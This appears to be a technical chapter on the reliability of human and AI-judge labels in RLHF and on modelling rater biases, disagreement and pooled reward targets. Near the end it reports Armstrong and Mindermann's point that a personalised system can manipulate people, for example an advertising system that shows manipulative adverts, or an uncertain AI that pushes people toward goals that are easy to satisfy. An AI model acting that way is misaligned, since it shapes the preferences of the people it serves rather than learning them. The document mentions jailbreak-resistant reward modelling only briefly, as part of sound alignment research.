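AI judges don't get tired or fear losing their pay, and they can repeat a task cheaply. In September 2026, Reiter, Kern and colleagues, in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, tested whether the judges' labels also stay consistent when the task is changed in reasonable ways. Seven language models, including GPT-5.4, GPT-4o-mini and several Llama and Mistral models, labelled offensive language and hate speech in the 3,000 tweets from Kern and colleagues' earlier experiment.

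The researchers created 12 versions of the task by combining three choices. The models answered the questions about offensive language and hate speech separately, or together in either order. They rated one tweet or six at a time, with or without giving a confidence score. The definitions stayed the same, and each model completed every version three times.

| Comparison | Median kappa |
|---|---|
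| Same model and version, different runs | 0.91 |
| Same model, different versions | 0.76 |
| Model and the majority of human raters | 0.54 |

The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across the combinations of model and version. A developer who only reran one version would have missed this variation and found the labels very reliable. For offensive language, the usual margin of error for 3,000 tweets is 1.5 percentage points. It grows to 11.1 points after including variation between runs and versions, and to 12.8 after also including the choice of model.

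Human labels also depend on the task design, but they varied less than the models' labels in this comparison. The share labelled offensive had a standard deviation of 4.6 points across the models' six versions without confidence scores and 3.3 points across the five human versions. For hate speech, the standard deviations were 5.1 and 2.7 points. The human and AI versions weren't identical, so the comparison is approximate. People's reactions to a design change are also a poor guide to a model's. Asking both questions together lowered the share that people labelled offensive by 6.0 points but raised the models' share by 2.7 points.

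Reiter and colleagues conclude that confidence scores can't replace a test of several versions. Just asking for a score raised the share of tweets labeled offensive by 2.3 points. But the results in their appendix are more encouraging. In about 93% of comparisons, GPT-5.4 gave a lower confidence score to a tweet whose label changed between versions than to one whose label stayed the same. The scores were much worse at predicting whether people would agree with the model.

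These results may overstate the problem for RLHF, because many of the changes were in a model's threshold for calling something offensive, and a judge that compares two answers doesn't need such a threshold. The experiment also left out Claude and Gemini, and its models are older than the best ones available in late 2026. Still, it shows why rerunning one AI judge can't replace a panel of independent raters, since the runs largely repeat the same errors.

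Labelling with a model is cheap enough that a developer can check the labels by running the whole task in several versions and sending people the items whose labels change. Labelling all 3,000 tweets three times with GPT-5.4, one tweet at a time, cost $12.33, while 9,000 human judgments would cost $4,500 at the 50 cents that Chen and Zhang paid for each toxicity judgment. With GPT-5.4, the labels changed for about 14% of the tweets. People should also label a random sample of the items whose labels stay the same, because a model can make the same mistake in every version.

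## Changing how the learning algorithm models raters

A developer who already has a set of labels can't redesign the task that produced them, but can still change how the learning algorithm interprets them. The developer can replace the Bradley-Terry model with a model of the rater that allows for particular errors or for differences between raters. Every such model has to attribute a rater's choices partly to what the rater wants and partly to error, and the choices alone don't determine how much to attribute to each.

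### Why choices alone do not reveal preferences

Suppose a rater picks the longer of two answers 73% of the time. Three very different raters would do this.

| Rater | Preference | Way of choosing | What an AI system should learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Longer answers are better by 1 unit | Usually picks the preferred answer (β = 1) | To write longer answers |
| Anti-rational | Shorter answers are better by 1 unit | Usually picks the less preferred answer (β = −1) | To write shorter answers |
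| Indifferent | None | Leans towards longer answers out of habit (κ = 1) | Nothing about length |

The Bradley-Terry formula with a habit term gives a probability of 0.73 in all three cases, so these raters could not be told apart with any number of labels.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the problem is general. They describe a person as a reward function R, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into the observed behaviour π, so that p(R) = π. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that connects them, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that behaviour. More data would not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

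An AI system that acted on such evidence could go badly wrong. Whatever it did, there would be some reward function compatible with the observed behaviour under which its loss, compared with the best it could have done, was at least half the worst possible loss.

Choosing the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well, as scientists often do, doesn't help here. The anti-rational explanation is only two minus signs longer than the rational one, and the explanation that people want exactly what they do is also simple. A realistic explanation is much longer because it has to specify each bias in detail, such as why anchoring seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the unrealistic explanations are close to the simplest possible, given a reasonable programming language to write them in. They conjecture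 that the realistic one is more complex, and support this with informal arguments.

They illustrate the problem with a game of poker. Alice holds a hand that Bob is very unlikely to beat, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls. She may want to win money and be judging her chances by the odds. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and be judging her chances by his confidence. The call fits both explanations. Someone who could see the procedure Alice used to decide might be able to tell which is true, provided they knew what its parts meant. Raters' response times and eye movements offer a little evidence of this kind.

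One objection is that people constantly judge each other's wishes and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which goals are likely and what behaviour is reasonable, which they cannot have learned from observation alone. Experiments on raters also rely on such assumptions. Researchers call it a bias when raters favour the answer on the left because they assume, safely, that nobody wants an answer for being on the left. It is much less safe to assume that nobody wants an answer for being longer.

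### Assumptions that make inference possible

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to have a program learn people's biases with as few assumptions as possible. They considered three:

- The person makes decisions in the same way across similar tasks. This is not enough alone, because someone could be anti-rational in every task.
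- The person's behaviour is close to the best possible. This excludes the anti-rational explanation.
- The observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks, and can learn the person's biases from those.

For raters, the second assumption resembles requiring β to be positive, and it fails when a shared bias leads most of them to prefer the worse output. The third assumption corresponds to including items with known answers.

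The researchers tested these ideas on twelve simulated agents moving around small grids towards rewards. Some agents were short-sighted, some misjudged risks, and half also made random errors. A program inferred from their moves which squares they valued. The researchers then calculated how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect using those inferences.

| What the program assumed | Average share of the maximum reward |
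|---|---|
| The agent is optimal | 67.0% |
| The agent is optimal apart from random errors | 79.7% |
| The agent's biases are the same as in tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| The agent's biases are unknown, but it is close to optimal | 86.4% |
| The agent's biases are unknown, and it may be far from optimal | 2.6% |

The program in the last row predicted the agents' moves best. On new grids, it predicted 72% of the optimal agent's moves, compared with 64% for the program that started from near-optimal behaviour. Its score of 2.6% was the same for all twelve agents, which suggests that it had learned to predict moves without using the inferred rewards. A developer who tests a reward model only on how well it predicts new labels could miss the same kind of failure.

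To learn the biases, the program had to use a neural network that planned only approximately, which hurt its performance. An exact planner with a fixed model of the agent did better on all six agents that made no random errors, even though that model was wrong for most of them. But it collected less than 10% of the reward for two of the agents that did make random errors. Shah and colleagues conclude that a practical method would combine data with knowledge of specific human biases.

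### Building known biases into the model

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) specified possible biases in advance, and their program inferred a person's preferences and biases together. One bias was hyperbolic discounting, which makes people overvalue what they can have immediately. Someone might prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives.

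Suppose a person sets out for a distant restaurant they love but stops at a nearer one they like less. A model that allows only for random errors infers from the stop that they prefer the nearer restaurant. If another person makes a long detour to avoid passing the nearer restaurant, the same model treats the detour as a random error. A model that includes temptation can infer in both cases that the person wanted to reach the distant restaurant.

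Assuming the wrong bias can be as misleading as assuming none. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, works through the night and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a program that assumed hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing at night.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied how much such mistakes matter by simulating agents with several kinds of bias, including optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control. An observer who treated a biased agent as merely noisy could do worse than one who ignored the agent's behaviour and kept their initial beliefs. An observer who knew the kind of bias but misjudged its strength often did much better than one who assumed only noise.

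An observer who models a bias correctly can learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. In a simulated driving task, the driver had one of four possible sets of preferences about speed and safety. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever their preferences, so the observer learned almost nothing about them. A driver who planned only three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake, but only when they valued speed highly, so the observer learned about half of what there was to know about their preferences.

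The Bradley-Terry model relies on the same principle. If a rater always picks the better answer, their choices show which answer is better but not by how much. The size of the gap can be estimated when the rater sometimes errs, for example by picking the better answer only 73% of the time, but the estimate is reliable only if the errors follow the assumed formula. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that benefiting from biases requires precise models of them, and in their simulations they knew the biases exactly because they had written them.

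Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic about imperfect models. They measured a model's error by its KL divergence from the person's behaviour, which is zero when the model gives every choice its true probability. They proved that a tiny error can ruin the inference in the worst case, but only by making the person behave oddly at exactly the actions in the dataset. Under a further condition, they proved that

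average squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

Here c is larger when behaviour distinguishes more sharply between possible rewards. Roughly, the condition requires that raising the value of chocolate never makes someone who prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. When the condition holds, better models of people guarantee a tighter limit on the error.

They also recorded ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. The researchers inferred the pad's location more accurately as they moved their model from near-optimal play towards how these people played. However, they built the better models by mixing in a program trained to imitate those same players. A developer with a set of labels has no such program for separating raters' errors from their preferences.

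A small divergence can also reverse a ranking when two answers are close. In the earlier example of a rater with a habit of picking longer answers, the shorter answer was better by 0.5, but the fitted scores put the longer one ahead by 0.5. The KL divergence between that rater and an ordinary Bradley-Terry rater is only about 0.12.

### Raters' beliefs about what the AI can do

Some labels that look like errors may come from a rater's mistaken belief. Suppose a rater compares two videos of a self-driving car, one in which it takes a short road along a cliff and one in which it takes a longer, safer road. The cliff road is better for a car that drives perfectly and worse for one that sometimes swerves, so the rater's choice depends partly on how well they expect the car to drive after training.

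Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, include this expectation in the formula for raters' choices:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(advantage of A − advantage of B)))

An action's advantage is again how much better it is than the learner's usual behaviour, but here the rater calculates it for the AI they imagine, and α takes the place of β. The regret model that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught their participants is the special case in which raters imagine a perfect AI.

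Suppose a safe action is worth 0 points, and a risky action leads to a second choice where the AI gains 10 points if it chooses correctly and loses 10 if it doesn't. A rater who thinks the AI will choose correctly 90% of the time values the risky action at 8 points and prefers it. If the AI actually chooses correctly only 40% of the time, the risky action is worth −2 points, and training on this rater's label makes the AI worse.

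In simulations on a grid with cliffs, the researchers varied how often the AI moved at random and how often the simulated raters thought it did. Accurate beliefs gave the best result at three of the four levels of randomness. When the AI moved at random half the time, raters who expected perfect play taught it to walk too close to the cliffs.

The researchers also tested whether beliefs affect real people's choices. Before comparing 15 pairs of driving videos, some participants watched the car drive well, some watched it drift between lanes and crash, and others watched neither. Each pair contained a faster drive and a more cautious one. People who had seen the crash chose the cautious drives more often than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), although the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from people who had seen neither.

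The result is weaker than it looks from the p-value alone. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the researchers analysed only answers given with extreme confidence. The crash video may also have made accidents more vivid without changing anyone's opinion of this car. Showing some participants a crash by a different car would help to test this.

Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about an AI's limitations, or regularly showing them its latest behaviour. This is easier than estimating each rater's beliefs from labels, which would add another unknown to the model. Raters' skill can also change. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied how to infer the goals of someone who is still learning a task. They proved that the inference works for some combinations of learner and algorithm, and that no such guarantee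 is possible for others.

### Weighting each label by its likely bias

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* describes a method that gives each label its own rationality parameter. An AI judge reads the question, both answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The algorithm then sets

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

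θ is the threshold at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls around that point. With k at 10 and θ at 0.5, a label with a bias score of 0.8 gets a β of about 0.05, and one with a score of 0.2 gets about 0.95.

If a bias misleads most raters, the learning algorithm can't correct it with a single positive β, the assumed reliability of a rater's choice. It can correct the bias by giving labels for the worse answer a lower β than labels for the better one. Suppose three raters choose a biased answer and one chooses the correct one. With β at 1 for everyone, the fitted reward gap is 1.1 in favour of the biased answer. With β at 0.05 for the three biased labels and 0.95 for the correct one, the gap is about 2.6 in favour of the correct answer.

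The judge scores the rater's choice rather than the question, so a rater who answers a misleading question correctly keeps a high weight. In the Linda problem, people read about a woman who campaigned against discrimination as a student, then say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A method that discounted every label on this question would also discount the correct ones.

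The researchers used two sets of questions designed to provoke such errors, one of 205 and the other of about 29,000. They paired the correct answer to each question with an answer that reflected a bias. They simulated the labels instead of collecting them from people. By default, three labels favoured the biased answer for every one that favoured the correct answer. They then trained a reward model on the labels and used it to train the language model Mistral-7B.

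On the larger set, the untrained language model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time. The training had these effects:

| Biased labels for each correct one | Correct answers with β fixed at 1 | Correct answers with variable β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

In the middle row, a quarter of the labels were correct, but the model trained with a fixed β gave hardly any correct answers. Other fixed values of β, and random ones, did about as badly. On the smaller set, variable β raised accuracy by 8.3 points over the untrained model, to 49.2%, but the test had only 21 questions and the improvement was not statistically significant. Performance on a separate test of truthfulness barely changed.

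The method depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 kinds of bias that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, variable β improved the results by over 80 points compared with fixed β. For the four kinds on which its accuracy was below 55%, the improvement was at most 1 point. With random noise added to the judge's scores, the weights still helped more than they hurt, but the researchers calculated this from the weights without retraining the models. Random noise is also a mild test, because a judge that shared the raters' bias would consistently give the highest weight to the wrong labels.

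The researchers used known answers to construct the labels and to choose k and θ. They also used 20 examples of each kind of bias, with known answers, to find the kinds on which the judge tended to get things backwards, and reversed its scores there. The experiment therefore relied on the third assumption that Shah and colleagues considered, that the observer knows what people want in some tasks. Developers can satisfy this assumption for probability puzzles, but less easily for questions about tone or tact.

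It is also unclear what the simulated human labels contributed. On the larger set, the judge identified the more biased answer in 82% of pairs, while three quarters of the labels were wrong. The experiment compared variable β with fixed and random values. A harder test would be to train a reward model on the judge's choices alone and see whether it did as well.

The researchers acknowledge a risk of paternalism when an AI overrules what people say they prefer. They reply that they do this only where decades of psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. That defence is persuasive for the Linda problem. But if raters prefer longer answers, the judge has to decide whether this is a bias or a taste, using assumptions that can't be tested against the labels.

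### Keeping raters apart

A developer can record who gave each label and model each rater separately. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic method in 1979, which estimates raters' error rates without an answer key. The algorithm provisionally treats the majority's labels as correct and estimates how often each rater departs from them. It then re-estimates the correct labels, giving more weight to the more reliable raters, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

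If raters err independently, each rater's weight is the logarithm of the odds that they are right. A rater who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. The more accurate rater therefore outweighs five of the less accurate ones combined.

The same procedure can make a shared bias worse. If seven raters in ten wrongly prefer padded answers, the algorithm treats their labels as correct and marks the other three raters as unreliable. The data would fit equally well if the labels were reversed and the seven were unreliable. The algorithm settles on the first explanation because it starts from the majority's labels, which relies on most raters usually being right.

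Liu and colleagues describe the equivalent for comparisons, which gives each rater a separate β. They object that one number per rater is too crude, since the same person may judge some kinds of prompt reliably and others poorly. Newer models let β depend on the type of prompt or on the rater's background.

These methods still assume that all raters are trying to report the same ranking. Other models let the rankings differ. A neural network can share most of its layers between raters but have a separate output for each, so it predicts each rater's label before the labels are combined. In jury learning, proposed in 2022, the developer specifies the make-up of a jury, such as how many members should belong to a group that a comment insults, and the system predicts how such jurors would vote. The developer must therefore state whose views count, but the votes are predictions for jurors who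 have not seen the item.

A personalised reward model gives the same answer a different score for each rater. In one version that Liu and colleagues describe,

score = v × Θ × φ

φ is a list of numbers describing the answer, v is a list describing the rater, and Θ is a table that links them. The table is "low-rank", which means that it explains raters' differences through a few underlying dimensions, such as how much they like detail or caution. Raters with few labels can then borrow information from others who resemble them.

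A developer can also model how raters differ in order to discount those differences. Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* explains how Community Notes, the social network X's system for adding context to posts, does this. The system treats each rating of a note as the sum of the rater's general generosity, the note's quality, the match between the rater's viewpoint and the note's, and noise. It publishes notes whose quality term is high. Praise from only one political side is mostly attributed to the viewpoint match, so a note needs support from people who usually disagree. A bias that both sides share, such as a preference for confident writing, would still raise the quality term.

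Liu and colleagues see the choice of target as the central problem. A developer could aim for the average rater's ranking, a separate ranking for each group or person, or a compromise that nobody strongly dislikes. A developer who pools all the labels is also choosing a target, usually without meaning to.

### What a pooled reward model learns

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what that target is. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects labels but that the reward model can't see, such as who the rater was, what instructions they had or how tired they were. They proved that an ordinary reward model combines these contexts by a voting rule called the Borda count:

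Borda count of an answer = average probability that raters prefer it to another answer

The reward model ranks one answer above another exactly when the first answer has a higher Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a reward model that can assign any score to each answer.

Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers a, b, c from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them b, c, a.

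| Answer | Share preferring it to a | Share preferring it to b | Share preferring it to c | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| b | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| c | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model ranks b first, although 60% of raters prefer a to b. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about 0.31 for b, 0 for a and −1.24 for c. If the language model was initially equally likely to give a or b, policy training with λ = 0.05 would make b about 450 times as likely as a.

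That may be a reasonable outcome, because nobody ranks b last. But it depends on which other answers were in the comparison. If raters had compared only a and b, a would have won. Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% falsely reported that they preferred c to b, b's average would fall to 40% and their favourite would win.

The Stanford chapter similarly connects direct preference optimization, which skips the separate reward model, to a voting rule. It warns that the connection no longer holds when developers show raters some kinds of answer more often than others, or when different groups rate different pairs. Both are common, so a real system may follow a voting rule that has no simple description.

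The Borda count also doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an AI system that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about grants for poorer students. If 80% of users lose 1 point each from seeing this information and the other 20% gain 20 each, showing it is worth 3.2 points per user on average. But a reward model trained on the users' comparisons learns to give higher scores to answers that leave it out.

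Distributional preference learning has the reward model give each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. A wide range is a sign to the developer that some hidden context matters. In a test on the HH-RLHF dataset, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, the method detected the conflict without information about which labels came from which task.

Developers can use the range to make a system more cautious. Suppose detailed instructions for picking a lock score 8 from raters judging helpfulness and 0 from raters judging harmlessness, while a general explanation scores 4 and 3. The instructions have the higher average (4 against 3.5), but their scores are each 4 points from that average, while the explanation's are 0.5 points from its own. If the developer subtracts this spread from the average, the explanation gets 3 and the instructions get 0.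 According to the paper, penalising uncertain scores in this way made the reward model much less likely to prefer responses that comply with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a system's safety training.

A wide range can come from raters with firm but opposing values or from raters who change their minds from day to day. Only repeated labels from the same people can distinguish the two.

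### Personalising to an unstable rater

The example with three answers also applies to a single rater. A rater who ranks the answers a, b, c on 60% of days and b, c, a on the rest would produce the same percentages as the divided group. A personalised reward model would put b first for this rater too, although b is the rater's favourite on only 40% of days.

With few labels, a personalised model can also fit a preference that the rater doesn't have. Suppose a rater has no preference between warm and neutral answers, compares them four times, and tosses a coin each time. There is a 62.5% chance that one kind of answer wins at least three times. A three-to-one split gives a fitted gap of 1.1, and policy training with λ at 0.5 turns equal odds into nine to one. The rater would then get an assistant with a distinct manner they never asked for.

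Statisticians deal with this by pulling each person's estimate towards the group's average, more strongly when there are fewer labels. How strongly they should pull it depends on how much of a rater's difference from the group lasts. The illustrative variances used earlier were 20 for lasting differences about items and 30 for changes between occasions. With one rating, lasting differences would then account for only 40% of the variance in a rater's difference from the group. Averaging ratings from four occasions would raise that share to 73%. A developer needs repeated ratings to calculate either figure.

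More labels reduce random error but make a habit look more like a firm preference. The Stanford chapter describes a smart pantry that observes someone eating Doritos whenever they are available. The person may want to eat more healthily but give in out of habit, and each observation still strengthens the pantry's inference that they want Doritos. The chapter suggests including a rater's temporary state, such as fatigue, in the model as an unobserved variable. To identify that state, the developer would still need an assumption about how it changes choices, or a record of something related to it, such as the time since the last break.

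A personalised system also influences the choices it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of an advertising system that shows people manipulative adverts and concludes from their purchases that they like the products. They also show that an AI system unsure what someone wants can expect to gain by pushing that person towards goals that are easy to satisfy.

Developers can test for some of these problems by comparing how well a model predicts a rater's labels from the same session and from weeks later. Suppose a personalised model predicts a rater's other labels from the same session better than a pooled model does. That advantage could come from the rater's mood, the previous items or a suggested answer. If it disappears for labels that the same rater gives weeks later, with the items in a new order and the suggestions removed, the model has learned the effects of the session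 rather than something lasting about the rater. If the advantage remains, it could still come from habit, so the developer would also have to change the purpose of the task, as in the devaluation test.
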